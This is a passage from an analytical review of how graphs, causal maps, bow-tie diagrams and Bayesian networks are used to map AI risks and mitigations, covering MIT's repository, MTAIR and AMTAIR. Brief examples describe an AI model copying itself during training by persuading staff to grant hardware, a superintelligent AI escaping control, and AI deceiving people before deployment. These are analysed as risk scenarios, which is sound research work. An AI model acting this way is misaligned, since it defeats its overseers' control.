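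Competitive dynamics, one of the 24 risks in MIT's list, is close to the competitive pressure in the six-node graph. It refers to developers and states racing to build and deploy AI in ways that compromise safety. To find out who should act on it, a reader can open MIT's data explorer or download the spreadsheet, keep only the mitigations coded to that risk, and count them by actor. For a guide, the entries are more valuable than the counts because each one leads back to a document that the reader can consult.

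A small example with invented entries shows what the numbers mean. Suppose only two frameworks address competitive dynamics, and together they contain five proposals.

| Framework | Proposal | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| A | Require all developers to test before release | Government |
| A | Test thoroughly even if rivals release sooner | Developer |
| B | Test for hacking ability before setting a release date | Developer |
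| B | Test for help with making weapons before setting a release date | Developer |
| B | Pay an outside evaluator to check the tests | Developer |

The query returns four mitigations for developers and one for governments. These counts depend on how a framework groups its mitigations and whether MIT includes that framework, so they don't measure how much developers matter relative to governments or whether too little is expected of governments. Three of the four developer entries recommend much the same thing, thorough testing. If Framework B had put its two tests in one entry, the ratio would be three to one. If Framework B were entirely about racing, MIT's rules would exclude it, and the ratio would be one to one.

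The last case matters most in practice, because a risk with a large specialist literature could look neglected in the repository if its best documents cover only that risk. MIT suggests using the data to find underexplored areas of research, which is reasonable if researchers first check the specialist literature.

The count also covers only proposed mitigations, and the MIT team warns that the repository doesn't show which measures organisations use or how well those measures work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asks AI assistants that draw on its data to distinguish mitigations from evidence of their effectiveness.

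Some evidence suggests a wide gap between proposals and practice. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. Almost no company acknowledged competitive dynamics. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it than other companies. This is a reason to doubt that naming a responsible actor will get its attention.

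Saeri and colleagues point out that acknowledging a risk is only a rough proxy for acting on it. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or do nothing about one it has acknowledged. The sample also lacks several developers of the most capable systems because they are not publicly listed. Still, a company's own documents are better evidence of what it does than a list of other people's recommendations.

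*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) criticises MIT's earlier taxonomy for relying solely on published literature, and extends it with categories based on what organisations did after real AI failures. This approach would reveal responses that no framework had recommended, but it is less helpful for harms that have not yet occurred, since nobody has had to respond to them.

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, sorts countermeasures into MIT's earlier subcategories and records whether each has been proposed, designed or implemented, or evaluated. A similar column in the repository would clearly improve it, because readers could set aside everything that nobody had tried. But the column wouldn't show what the evaluations found, since a countermeasure that failed its test would also be listed as evaluated.

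### A guide to arguments

A researcher who knows which organisations and proposals exist may still not know the arguments about them. For example, some people think interpretability research could do harm by speeding up progress in AI capabilities. None of the four designs is built to show the main replies to that claim. *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* describes an attempt to build a graph that would show them.

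Its author spent one to two months on a prototype meant to help people decide whether to support, oppose or ignore policies such as interpretability rules in the United States or limits on collaboration with China. The graph had four main types of node: claims and arguments, policy proposals, research questions, and "reality variables" (conditions in the world). The author drew it in ORA-Lite, a free network program from Carnegie Mellon University. The program was adequate for experiments but didn't seem to let several people work on a graph at once. The author acknowledged that the prototype was unpolished and that many of its links were placeholders without defined meanings yet.

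The project put concepts before numbers, while similar efforts, such as Modeling Transformative AI Risks, focused more on collecting estimates and calculating probabilities from them. The author wanted first to save people time on reading and brainstorming, using a structure that could include numbers later. The author worried that a heavily quantitative platform might not attract the critical mass of contributors that a shared platform needs. This is plausible, because people can use a list of objections to a policy without agreeing on how likely each objection is to be right.

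The author imagined a researcher who works on interpretability rules and needs to understand competition between the United States and China. Normally, this person would have to read about great-power relations, trade and regulation without knowing which parts mattered. With the graph, they could skim one or two ordinary reviews and then go straight to the relevant claims, replies and open questions. The author thought this could plausibly save more than half the time a literature review would otherwise take.

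That figure is a guess, and it leaves out the time needed to build the graph. Suppose a review takes 20 hours, the graph saves 10 of them, and the relevant part of the graph takes 200 hours to make. Twenty such readers would have to use it just to recover the time spent building it, not counting maintenance. The author suggested that about 20 interns and junior researchers, working flexible hours, could maintain the graph with at most one full-time senior person supervising them. The value of this work would therefore depend heavily on how many people used the graph and what the junior researchers would otherwise have done. The author listed the second of these among the assumptions that could cause the project to fail.

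The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, rejected the author's grant application about a month after receiving it. The author then stopped working on the project. They still thought it was worth exploring, but after years of projects that nobody seemed to care about, they had largely lost faith in their ability to judge which ones were valuable. The rejection is weak evidence against the idea, because the author reports no reasons for it and funders often turn down reasonable projects. As a result of the rejection, nobody tested the guess about saving time.

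One reader consoled the author by writing that knowledge representation and similar tools had "consumed many years of brilliant lives - usually with marginal results", and offered congratulations for not adding to those efforts. The reader named no failed projects, so the comment is hard to assess, but Woods's complaint about semantic networks shows that the difficulties are old.

The author's reasons for trying are still good. Much of what researchers learn never gets published, because there is no room for it or it is too preliminary. Replies to an argument are often scattered across papers on other subjects, and readers can't easily tell whether a paper represents its opponents fairly. When researchers answer each other, they tend to exchange whole articles instead of going point by point. The sceptical reader didn't dispute any of this. The disagreement is about whether a graph would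 fix enough of these problems to be worth the effort.

Language models would make a first version of the graph much cheaper, since they can draft reference pages for a few dollars each, as they do for the Longterm Wiki. But they also make the graph less necessary, because a researcher can now ask a model directly for the main replies to an argument. The graph's remaining advantage would be that other people could inspect and correct the same set of claims. To test whether that is enough, someone could give two groups of researchers the same policy question, let only one group use the graph, and compare how long they took and which arguments they missed.

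Even a successful trial would not show that the policies in the graph work. Defenders of graphs as guides can accept this, because they don't claim that a graph shows what effects an intervention would have. A donor can find PauseAI through the AISafety.com map without learning what PauseAI's campaigns achieve.

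## The case for graphs as maps of causal paths

A directory can help a donor find a campaign group, but choosing between campaigns takes some idea of how harm comes about and where people could stop it. Supporters of causal maps think that drawing the steps from a cause to a catastrophe can show this, even if nobody can put numbers on the steps. Someone who believes a technology could end in disaster can do little except oppose the technology, unless they can list the steps in between and look for the one that is easiest to prevent.

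### From dangerous research to catastrophe

Convergence Analysis starts from the claim that bioengineering could lead to extinction and breaks it into steps. A lab can create a dangerous pathogen without starting a pandemic, and humanity has survived every pandemic so far. Separating the steps raises questions that the original claim leaves out, such as whether survivors could rebuild after a collapse, and whether changing what scientists publish would be easier than stopping their research.

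The general version of the diagram has six steps. First, someone develops hazardous information, meaning knowledge that could help cause a catastrophe. The information then spreads, perhaps because a journal publishes it or a hacker steals it. Next, someone implements it, for example by stockpiling a pathogen or running an AI system outside the lab. A harmful event follows, which could kill anywhere from one person to billions. The fifth step is a collapse of civilisation, a drastic and lasting fall in population or social complexity across nearly the whole world. The last is an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

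Some disasters would skip steps, so the diagram has three shortcuts. Military scientists who release a pathogen they developed themselves go straight from development to implementation. A pathogen that accidentally escapes from a lab goes straight from development to the harmful event. A physics experiment that made the Earth uninhabitable would go from the harmful event to existential catastrophe with no collapse in between. This last example was chosen only for its clarity, not because it is likely.

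Each intervention acts on particular steps in a causal path. Before any harm occurs, people can control what information researchers develop and share, make labs safer, or restrict the equipment needed to use that information. After a harmful event, they can mitigate the damage, for example by producing treatments quickly. Seed banks would help survivors recover from a collapse, and well-stocked refuges could help with both mitigation and recovery.

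The shortcuts show why one intervention may not be enough. If researchers agreed never to publish methods for making dangerous pathogens, this could interrupt the route through spreading. But the military scientists would still know their own method, and an accident could still happen in the original lab. The table shows which routes each kind of prevention addresses.

| Route to the harmful event | Limits on publication | Limits on equipment | Safer labs |
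|---|---|---|---|
| Development, spreading, implementation | yes | yes | no |
| Development, implementation | no | yes | no |
| Accident during development | no | no | yes |

Equipment limits address two of the three routes, and safer labs address the third. Readers can work this out without knowing any probabilities, which is the best argument for this kind of map. But a measure that addresses a route may not close it, and the map gives no reason to think the three routes are equally likely. If nearly all the danger came from published methods, limits on publication could be the best choice even though they address only one route.

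In the six-node graph, the direct link from competitive pressure to harmful release is a similar shortcut, because it bypasses the testing rule.

The full diagram also includes catastrophes that begin with natural events or with risky human actions that have little to do with new technology, such as some nuclear wars. These need different kinds of prevention, but the later steps look much the same. For example, a refuge could help after an asteroid impact or a pandemic, but better information security would not prevent an asteroid impact.

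The author says the diagrams suit fast catastrophes better than slow ones, such as global warming. They were not designed to capture feedback, interactions between risks, long-term goals other than avoiding catastrophe, or futures in which humanity survives but never achieves much of what it could. They also don't show how large a risk is or how cost-effective an intervention would be, although the author would use them as a starting point for such estimates.

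### Several layers of defence

Convergence Analysis also argues for putting substantial resources into every stage, from prevention to recovery. Its reasoning comes from the paper *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. One layer of defence may be the best place to spend money at first, but once the cheap opportunities there run out, another layer becomes equally good value.

This argument depends on diminishing returns, and an invented example shows which returns must diminish. Suppose a threat causes an existential catastrophe only if three layers of defence (prevention, mitigation and recovery) all fail, and each layer fails half the time when a threat reaches it. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. A funder can spend two million dollars on one layer, or one million on each of two layers. The first column of the next table gives a layer's failure rate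 after spending of zero, one million and two million dollars.

| Failure rate of a layer | Chance of catastrophe, both millions on one layer | Chance of catastrophe, one million on each of two |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 35% | 8.75% | 8% |
| 50%, 40%, 32% | 8% | 8% |
| 50%, 40%, 30% | 7.5% | 8% |

In the first row, spreading the money is better. In the second, spreading has no advantage, even though the second million removes fewer percentage points than the first (8 instead of 10). In the third, each million removes 10 points and concentrating is better. Because the failure rates multiply, the result depends on the proportion of the remaining failures that each million removes. Spreading is better only if that proportion falls, as it does in the first row, from a fifth to an eighth.

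Returns probably do diminish in this sense for many kinds of safety work, because sensible people take the cheap and effective measures first. They may not diminish for a project with a large fixed cost. Half a refuge might protect nobody, so a funder who gave a little to every layer could end up with several unfinished projects that are no use. Shortcuts also weaken the argument, since money for recovery does nothing about a catastrophe that skips the collapse. Even where returns do diminish, the argument supports spending something on each layer but doesn't justify equal shares.

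### Drawing a map as a group

Convergence Analysis's diagrams are general, but a company usually wants to know about its own situation. Koessler and Schuett describe causal mapping as a way for a group to pool what its members know. The group brainstorms events related to an issue, clusters similar or related ones, and draws arrows to show how the events influence each other. It then searches the whole map for central events, clusters and feedback loops.

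Their example comes from a project to connect renewable energy to a local electricity grid. The events included missed deadlines, rising energy prices and tenants not signing up. Some related to suppliers, some to tenants and some to project management, so different people would probably have noticed them. Arrows from all three led to higher project costs, and cost overruns emerged as a major concern.

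Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies could map how some dangerous abilities of a model enable others, to help decide which abilities to test for. They also think the technique would suit competition between developers, which involves many interactions. For example, a company could map what would happen if developers agreed to outside audits, including whether to announce an audit before or after it takes place. The exercise is fairly quick, but leading the group can be difficult. Software lets people contribute anonymously, which might allow experts from rival companies to work on one map.

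### Warning signs of advanced AI

The best-known use of causal mapping in this field is *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper by Cremer and Whittlestone. They wanted to find early signs that AI was about to change society in large and hard-to-reverse ways, and called these signs "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. They proposed listing the abilities AI still lacked, mapping which ones would help to unlock others, and watching the ones that would unlock the most.

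They drew on interviews with 25 experts. Fourteen worked in machine learning or other areas of computer science, and the rest in fields such as philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and animal cognition. The interviewers asked which limitations of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, stood in the way of high-level machine intelligence. They defined this as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. The answers became a list of 34 milestones, including common sense, causal reasoning, object permanence and conscious perception.

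In the full version of the method, groups of experts with mixed backgrounds would draw the arrows, and vote if they couldn't agree. In this trial, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves. The 25 interviews therefore support the choice of nodes but not the arrows between them, and the arrows determine which abilities count as warning signs. Cremer and Whittlestone say in both versions of the paper that the map is far from definitive. Koessler and Schuett repeat the result without mentioning who drew the arrows, so their readers could give it more weight than it deserves.

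An arrow on this map means progress on one ability makes progress on another more likely. The two abilities chosen in the 2020 paper were those with the most outgoing arrows. One was symbol-like representation, the ability to form abstract concepts that a system can separate and recombine. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it in new situations and update it. An extract from the map shows five arrows leading out of flexible memory, with a reason for each. One reason is that a system has to remember what it did when rewards come long after actions.

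*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), a reprint of their 2021 article, adds a third sign: the ability to reason about things that can't be seen directly, such as another person's intentions. This version also counts an ability as a canary if it is a bottleneck, meaning that no other route leads to some important later ability.

It is hard to tell whether the warning signs have appeared, because the map defines them only in words. Language models now write grammatical prose and solve difficult mathematical problems, and the map places both grammar and mathematical reasoning downstream of symbol-like representation. Perhaps the models have developed such representations internally, in which case the first sign has already appeared. Or perhaps they learned grammar in some other way and the arrow was a poor guide. Neither outcome would clearly refute the arrow, since it means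 only that one ability makes another more likely. It is also hard to tell whether flexible memory has been achieved. One person might count a chatbot that saves notes between conversations, while another might require the model itself to keep learning.

The 2020 paper recommended creating benchmarks for the canaries and asking forecasters to predict progress on them. That would have helped, since people can't prepare if they recognise a sign only in hindsight. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge two problems that better measurement wouldn't solve. One ability might unlock others too quickly for anyone to respond, and a good map of the abilities AI still lacks could help researchers build them sooner. They would still rather have a rough map than leave each expert to guess separately, and they prefer a few false alarms to a missed warning. That preference seems right if an alarm only prompts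 people to pay attention, but a false alarm that led to new regulation would do more harm.

### Bow ties and their barriers

A bow tie diagram is simpler than a causal map. It has one unwanted event in the middle, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Preventive barriers stand between the causes and the event, and reactive barriers between the event and its consequences. Koessler and Schuett give the example of an AI model that copies itself during training. One cause would be that the model persuades a person to give it access to more hardware, and a possible barrier is to require several people to approve such access. One consequence is that staff might not know whether they had found every copy, so the company could install software that detects copies. The diagram makes it easy to spot any cause or consequence that has no barrier.

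If harmful release is the central event, the six-node graph gives only the left half of a bow tie. Competitive pressure is a cause and thorough testing is a barrier, but no node represents what happens after a release or who would respond. A simple bow tie cannot show that competitive pressure weakens testing, the barrier meant to block it. More elaborate bow ties can include conditions that make barriers fail, but Koessler and Schuett consider the technique unsuitable for competition between developers because it ignores interactions between causes, consequences and barriers.

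*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers of AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. Each developer drew a bow tie for one risk their team had tried to reduce. Fifteen described barriers that made the agent less adaptable, such as replacing its own planning with a fixed sequence of steps. Fourteen described checks on whether the agent had done its task correctly, and seven had users approve or revise its actions.

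Many of these barriers work by removing what makes an agent useful. Twelve developers said that reducing risk could make the agent perform worse, and 22 said it added engineering costs. The developers described these drawbacks in conversation, since a bow tie shows only where a barrier is placed. They also lacked reliable ways to test their barriers, so the diagrams often show measures that a team only hoped would help.

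*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) notes that some measures for managing risk can also be sources of risk. For example, some of the IBM teams had a second AI model check the first one's work. The second model is another part that can fail, and seven developers worried about errors building up as a system gains more parts. A simple bow tie can't show this risk because it has no arrow from a barrier back to the causes.

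A standard bow tie also does not show who is responsible for each barrier, which matters in a field with many separate organisations. Fifteen of the developers described risks that came from another team's work or that they considered someone else's job to handle. One team's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw, and the team that owned the tool did not consider fixing it a priority. A graph with nodes for actors could show this problem.

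### Six pathways to catastrophe

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces each of six risks from a hazard through an event to its consequences, and suggests measures near the start of the path (upstream) or further along it (downstream).

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Where to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | A model that could help make such weapons | Someone releases a dangerous agent | Upstream and downstream |
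| Cyberattack | A model capable of hacking | Someone carries out an attack | Upstream and downstream |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes bioweapons and drones | Mainly upstream |
| Gradual loss of control | AI with general abilities | AI displaces human workers | Mainly downstream |
| Environmental damage | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Use of carbon-intensive energy grows | Upstream and downstream |
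| International conflict | Unstable relations between states | Almost anything | Relations between states |

The fourth column supports the case for drawing paths. For a sudden loss of control, Chin mainly recommends halting development before models become too capable, since little could stop a superintelligent AI afterwards. For a gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that can do many useful things, which most people want, so measures have to come later. These include managing how society adopts AI and making sure people who lose their jobs can meet their basic needs. Someone who treated both risks simply as "loss of control" could miss this difference.

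The scheme suits some risks better than others. Environmental damage builds up continuously, so there is no single event to prevent. In the path to war, almost anything could be the trigger, so there is no specific target for intervention at that step. Chin also classes gradual loss of control and international conflict as non-linear risks, which can involve feedback and cascades, but there is no obvious way to show these in a sequence of hazard, event and consequence. Each path represents one scenario, without probabilities, and the scenario for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. Blocking every step of the biological path would therefore prevent one kind of biological attack but might do little about others.

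### What a missing arrow claims

All of these diagrams leave out most of the arrows they could contain, and the reader has to decide what the missing arrows mean. In a causal diagram meant for calculation, a missing arrow from A to B means that changing A would not change the probabilities of B's possible values if everything that does point to B were held fixed. A could still affect B through other nodes. Similarly, anyone who draws no further common causes of A and B is assuming that they have none outside the diagram.

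This makes a missing arrow a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out any direct effect, while an arrow allows for a large effect or a tiny one. On a strict reading of the six-node graph, the testing rule has no effect on competitive pressure. But a rule that made every developer test thoroughly could well reduce the pressure, because no rival could get ahead by skipping tests. The strict reading also implies that the evaluator affects harmful release only through testing, although an evaluator that found a serious danger could warn the public. The graph omits both arrows to stay small, and nobody has shown that the effects don't exist.

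Most published maps leave out some causal paths. Cremer and Whittlestone expect later research to add arrows to theirs, which could turn other abilities into canaries. Their arrows show only where one ability helps another, so a missing arrow doesn't show that one ability never hinders another. The bow tie format leaves out interactions altogether. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a further difficulty, which is that an AI system can create paths to failure that nobody had put in the diagram. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

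Looking for missing arrows can still improve a map. Convergence Analysis began with six steps in a row, joined by five arrows. Ten more arrows could skip forward over at least one step, and the three shortcuts are among them. Six of the other seven would lead to collapse or existential catastrophe without any harmful event, which the definitions more or less rule out. The seventh would lead from the spread of information to a harmful event without implementation. This could easily happen if a second lab repeated a published experiment, never used the result outside the lab, and had a leak. The author was illustrating important paths and presumably didn't mean to deny this one.

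With that arrow added, the map has four routes to the harmful event, and limits on publication, limits on equipment and safer labs each address two of them. On the original map, equipment limits addressed twice as many routes as either alternative, but only because this plausible arrow was missing.

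## The case for turning graphs into probability models

A funder choosing among three measures that each address two routes to harm needs to know how likely each route is and how often each measure would work. A graph alone doesn't show either, so some researchers conclude that it can support a decision only once its links have probabilities.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as both building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and severe each scenario is. It argues that scenarios without estimates can't help anyone make real trade-offs. Most published numbers about AI risk measure only what a model can do, such as its score on a hacking test. The harm also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves, so such a score is only one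 input to a risk model. Estimates for the whole path from hazard to harm would show at which step AI adds the most danger, and people could check them against later incidents and experiments.

### How a Bayesian network works

Each node in a Bayesian network has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead into it. A node without parents has a single probability. To find the probability that all the nodes take some particular set of values, one multiplies the matching entries, one from each table:

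P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". Statisticians call this product the network's factorisation. It is correct only if, once we know the values of a node's parents, the other nodes that aren't downstream of it tell us nothing more about it. If a factor missing from the graph, such as a developer's attitude to safety, affects both testing and harmful release, the product will be wrong.

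To turn the six-node graph into a small network, suppose that the developer and the evaluator stay as they are. The other four nodes each have two states. Pressure is high or low, the rule is in force or not, testing is thorough or not, and a harmful release happens or doesn't. The factorisation is

P(pressure, rule, testing, release) = P(pressure) × P(rule) × P(testing | pressure, rule) × P(release | pressure, testing)

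The probabilities in the next table are invented. The rule doesn't need a probability here, because the aim is to compare a world with the rule to one without it.

| Pressure | Thorough testing, no rule | Thorough testing, with the rule | Harmful release if tested | Harmful release if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (probability 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Low (probability 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

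A harmful release can happen under four combinations of pressure and testing. Multiplying the probabilities in each row and adding the products gives the total risk.

| Pressure | Thorough testing | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | yes | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0090 | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0210 |
| High | no | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.0840 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.0360 |
| Low | yes | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.0064 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0072 |
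| Low | no | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.0080 | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.0040 |
| Total | | 0.1074 | 0.0682 |

The risk of a harmful release is therefore 10.7 per cent without the rule and 6.8 per cent with it. The signs on the links were enough to show that the rule lowers the risk. With the network, we can also calculate that the reduction is 3.9 percentage points, and that 3.6 of those points come from situations of high pressure. If the numbers were real, a government might reasonably concentrate its inspectors on the developers in the closest race.

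The network also accounts for how the causes depend on each other. Without the rule, testing is thorough half the time overall. Someone who ignored the arrow from pressure to testing, and used 0.5 at both levels of pressure, would get a risk of 9.9 per cent instead of 10.7. The correct figure is higher because developers under high pressure skip tests more often, and skipping them raises the risk more when pressure is high.

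The same tables can be used to reason from effect to cause, which is what people mean when they praise Bayesian networks for updating on new evidence. Suppose there is no rule and a harmful release has happened. The probability that pressure was high rises from 60 to 87 per cent (0.0930 divided by 0.1074), and the probability that testing was thorough falls from 50 to 14 per cent.

The 6.8 per cent figure is a forecast of the policy's effect only if the arrows are causal and the third column of the first table describes what developers would do if a government imposed the rule.

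### How quickly the tables grow

A two-state node with k two-state parents needs 2^k probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' states. In the small network, testing has two parents, so it needs four probabilities. Adding a parent for whether the evaluator is present would raise that to eight, and adding another for which of two developers is involved would raise it to 16. A node with ten two-state parents needs 1,024.

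The graph still reduces the number of probabilities needed. The four-node network needs ten, including one for the rule, whereas listing every combination of the four nodes would need 15. The saving grows quickly as nodes are added, as long as most of them have few parents. Modellers therefore have a reason to leave arrows out, even though each missing arrow is a claim that needs its own justification.

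Modellers can also shorten a table by assuming that each cause produces the effect independently of the others. Under this assumption, called noisy-OR, a node with ten parents needs only 11 probabilities, one for each cause and one for the chance that the effect happens without any of them. But causes often strengthen each other's effects. In the example, noisy-OR would combine the separate effects of high pressure and missing tests into a 12.8 per cent chance of harmful release, compared with 20 per cent in the full table.

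Most of the remaining entries have to come from expert judgement, because few AI catastrophes have happened. In one exercise that Touzet and colleagues describe, Murray showed cybersecurity experts a series of increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve, and asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. Each answer is an entry in a table, the probability of success given a certain level of AI ability. Questions like this are specific enough to answer, but a large network needs hundreds of them.

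### From a diagram of disagreements to software

The best-known attempt to build such a model for AI risk as a whole started from a diagram without probabilities, which Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019 to show the main hypotheses on which AI safety researchers disagreed. Its boxes contained questions such as whether current machine learning will scale to human-level AI, whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, and whether a catastrophic failure would be hard to see coming. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" led from these questions to other hypotheses, scenarios and research approaches.

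The arrows stood for flows of evidence or loose relations, not causes. For example, Cottier and Shah noted that each feasible plan for making safe AI with current machine learning is some evidence that current machine learning will scale. A funder could pay for a hundred more such plans without changing whether it scales. Probabilities on arrows like these would help people keep their beliefs consistent, but they wouldn't show what any intervention achieves.

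Loose relations are also hard to quantify, because two experts asked to put a number on the same arrow could easily be answering different questions. When a reader asked why an arrow led from goal-directed AI to a scenario in which AI outcompetes humans economically, one of the creators was no longer certain of the original reason, only a few months after drawing it.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) builds on this diagram. David Manheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, had introduced the project as an attempt to convert a map of hypotheses into software that could hold probability estimates. The model has six main parts:

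- analogies and general beliefs about intelligence;
- the technical paths to high-level machine intelligence;
- how fast abilities might grow once it is near;
- whether training could produce a system that pursues goals of its own;
- how different kinds of safety research would affect the earlier questions;
- the ways in which people could lose control.

Funders would care most about the fifth part because it connects work they could fund to the risks in the rest of the model.

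The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for drawing and calculating decision models. Anyone with Windows could view the files in the free version, but editing the full model required an expensive licence. This made it harder to gather the criticism the project hoped for, since most readers could dispute a number only by writing a comment.

Manheim treated comments on the published model as a form of expert elicitation, which means collecting judgements from people who know a subject. Comments can reveal a missing hypothesis, but filling in a node's probability table requires a separate answer for every combination of its parents' values. The abstract of the 2022 report describes software that "can incorporate" probability estimates, but gives no estimate of the risk of catastrophe. By then, several people had put a great deal of work into the structure alone, which suggests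 that a complete model would take a lot of labour.

### Extracting networks from text

Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to remove this bottleneck with language models. His system, AMTAIR, turns a written argument about AI risk into a Bayesian network. The network is meant to represent what the argument's author believes, so even a perfect extraction would reproduce any mistakes in the argument.

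The system works in two stages. In the first, a language model looks for phrases such as "leads to" and "depends on", and writes an outline in which each cause is indented below its effect. For example, it would produce a chain of four nodes from a passage in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general human-level abilities, brings rapid self-improvement, which brings power-seeking, which endangers humanity. A person can correct the outline before any numbers are added.

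In the second stage, a program turns the outline into a list of questions, one for each probability, and the language model answers them. The model copies numbers in the text and, where there are none, translates words such as "likely" into numbers. Another procedure fills the remaining gaps by assuming maximum uncertainty, which means 50 per cent for a two-state node with no other information.

These default values are not conservative for rare events, although Meyer's chapter *AMTAIR* describes them that way. Suppose a text about the four-node example gave every probability except the chance of harmful release after thorough testing under low pressure. Filling that gap with 0.5 instead of 0.02 would raise the total risk without the rule from 10.7 to 26.1 per cent, and more than half of that risk would come from developers that tested thoroughly under low pressure.

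The chapter first tries the method on a textbook example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. This network needs seven probabilities, but the program generates 18 questions. The extra questions cover the probability that each statement is false and overall probabilities that the tables already determine, so the answers can contradict each other. In the chapter's results, rain has a probability of 20 per cent, and the sprinkler runs 1 per cent of the time when it rains and 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The sprinkler's overall probability must therefore be 32.2 per cent. The results instead list 44.8 per cent for the sprinkler, which is higher than either conditional figure, and 32.2 per cent for wet grass, so the two values appear to have been swapped.

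### Carlsmith's argument as a network

Meyer's main demonstration uses Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe. AMTAIR turned the argument into a network of 23 nodes and 29 links, up to six levels deep, and generated more than 100 probability questions. The graph keeps the number of probabilities manageable, since assigning one to every combination of 23 two-state nodes would otherwise take 8,388,607 numbers.

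One node represents the decision to deploy AI systems that may be misaligned. Its parents are the strength of the incentives to build such systems and whether the AI deceives people.

| Incentives to build | AI deceives people | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | yes | 0.90 |
| Strong | no | 0.75 |
| Weak | yes | 0.60 |
| Weak | no | 0.30 |

The table makes a vague idea easy to dispute. For example, it shows deception adding 15 percentage points when incentives are strong and 30 when they are weak. A critic could accept that deception matters but argue that it matters more when incentives are strong. However, the critic may be disputing a number that isn't Carlsmith's, because the language model used his estimates where it found them and inferred the other values. Readers therefore need a record of which numbers came from Carlsmith and which the model inferred.

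There is a more serious problem at the end of the network. The published excerpt gives human disempowerment a probability of 20.8 per cent, and existential catastrophe a probability of 95 per cent if disempowerment happens and zero if it doesn't. These figures imply an overall probability of catastrophe of 19.8 per cent, but the excerpt lists it as 5 per cent, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The published code labels and colours each node using the listed figure, so someone looking at the picture would see 5 per cent and have no reason to suspect a contradiction.

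The error would affect any policy analysis built on the network. In an illustrative assessment, *AMTAIR* suggests that requiring systems to be certified as safe before deployment could cut the risk from about 5 to about 1.2 per cent, a reduction of nearly 4 percentage points. The same proportional cut from 19.8 per cent would remove 15 points. Software could catch the error by recalculating every overall probability from the tables and comparing it with the listed one.

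### How well the extraction works

To judge the extractions, Meyer needed to know how much two careful people would agree. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, both experienced in formal logic and argument analysis, separately extracted networks from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen. The paper argues that current and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk, for example by worsening arms races or political decisions. Each extraction took four to six hours.

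*AMTAIR* reports that the two people agreed almost perfectly on the central risks and how they connect. They disagreed much more about probabilities, which included the chance of nuclear conflict if AI has compromised political decision-making. Their estimates differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The paper's wording allowed for such differences, since a phrase like "may intensify cyber warfare" could reasonably mean anything from 40 to 70 per cent.

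*Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix to the thesis, includes a structure from the exercise that helps to explain the disagreement. It has 15 nodes and 20 links. Six nodes feed directly into existential risk: unaligned AGI, near-term AI, nuclear conflict, biological threats, natural threats and environmental catastrophe. If each node has two states, the existential risk node alone requires 2⁶, or 64, probabilities, and the whole network requires 108. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give few explicit estimates, so the reader would have to supply most of these numbers.

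Even the agreement on structure is hard to interpret, because the thesis reports no score for it. The two people used different names for some nodes, such as "corporate power" and "state-corporation relations", and somebody had to decide that these meant the same thing. They also had trouble with relations that mix causes with definitions. For example, a causal arrow from monitoring citizens to a stable repressive regime would be justified if monitoring helps to cause such a regime, but not if it is part of what makes a regime repressive.

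This exercise measured how far people agree with each other, and it gives much less evidence of how well AMTAIR agrees with people. *AMTAIR* reports that the system processed the same paper in under two minutes, but the appendix treats how the system would handle the paper as an open question. For Carlsmith's argument, the chapter reports strong agreement on the main causal chain and probabilities within the range of the human interpretations. It gives no scores for either claim, and a range 30 points wide would be easy to fall within. The chapter's figure of 70 to 80 per cent structural accuracy is a level at which Meyer thinks the system would be useful, not a result.

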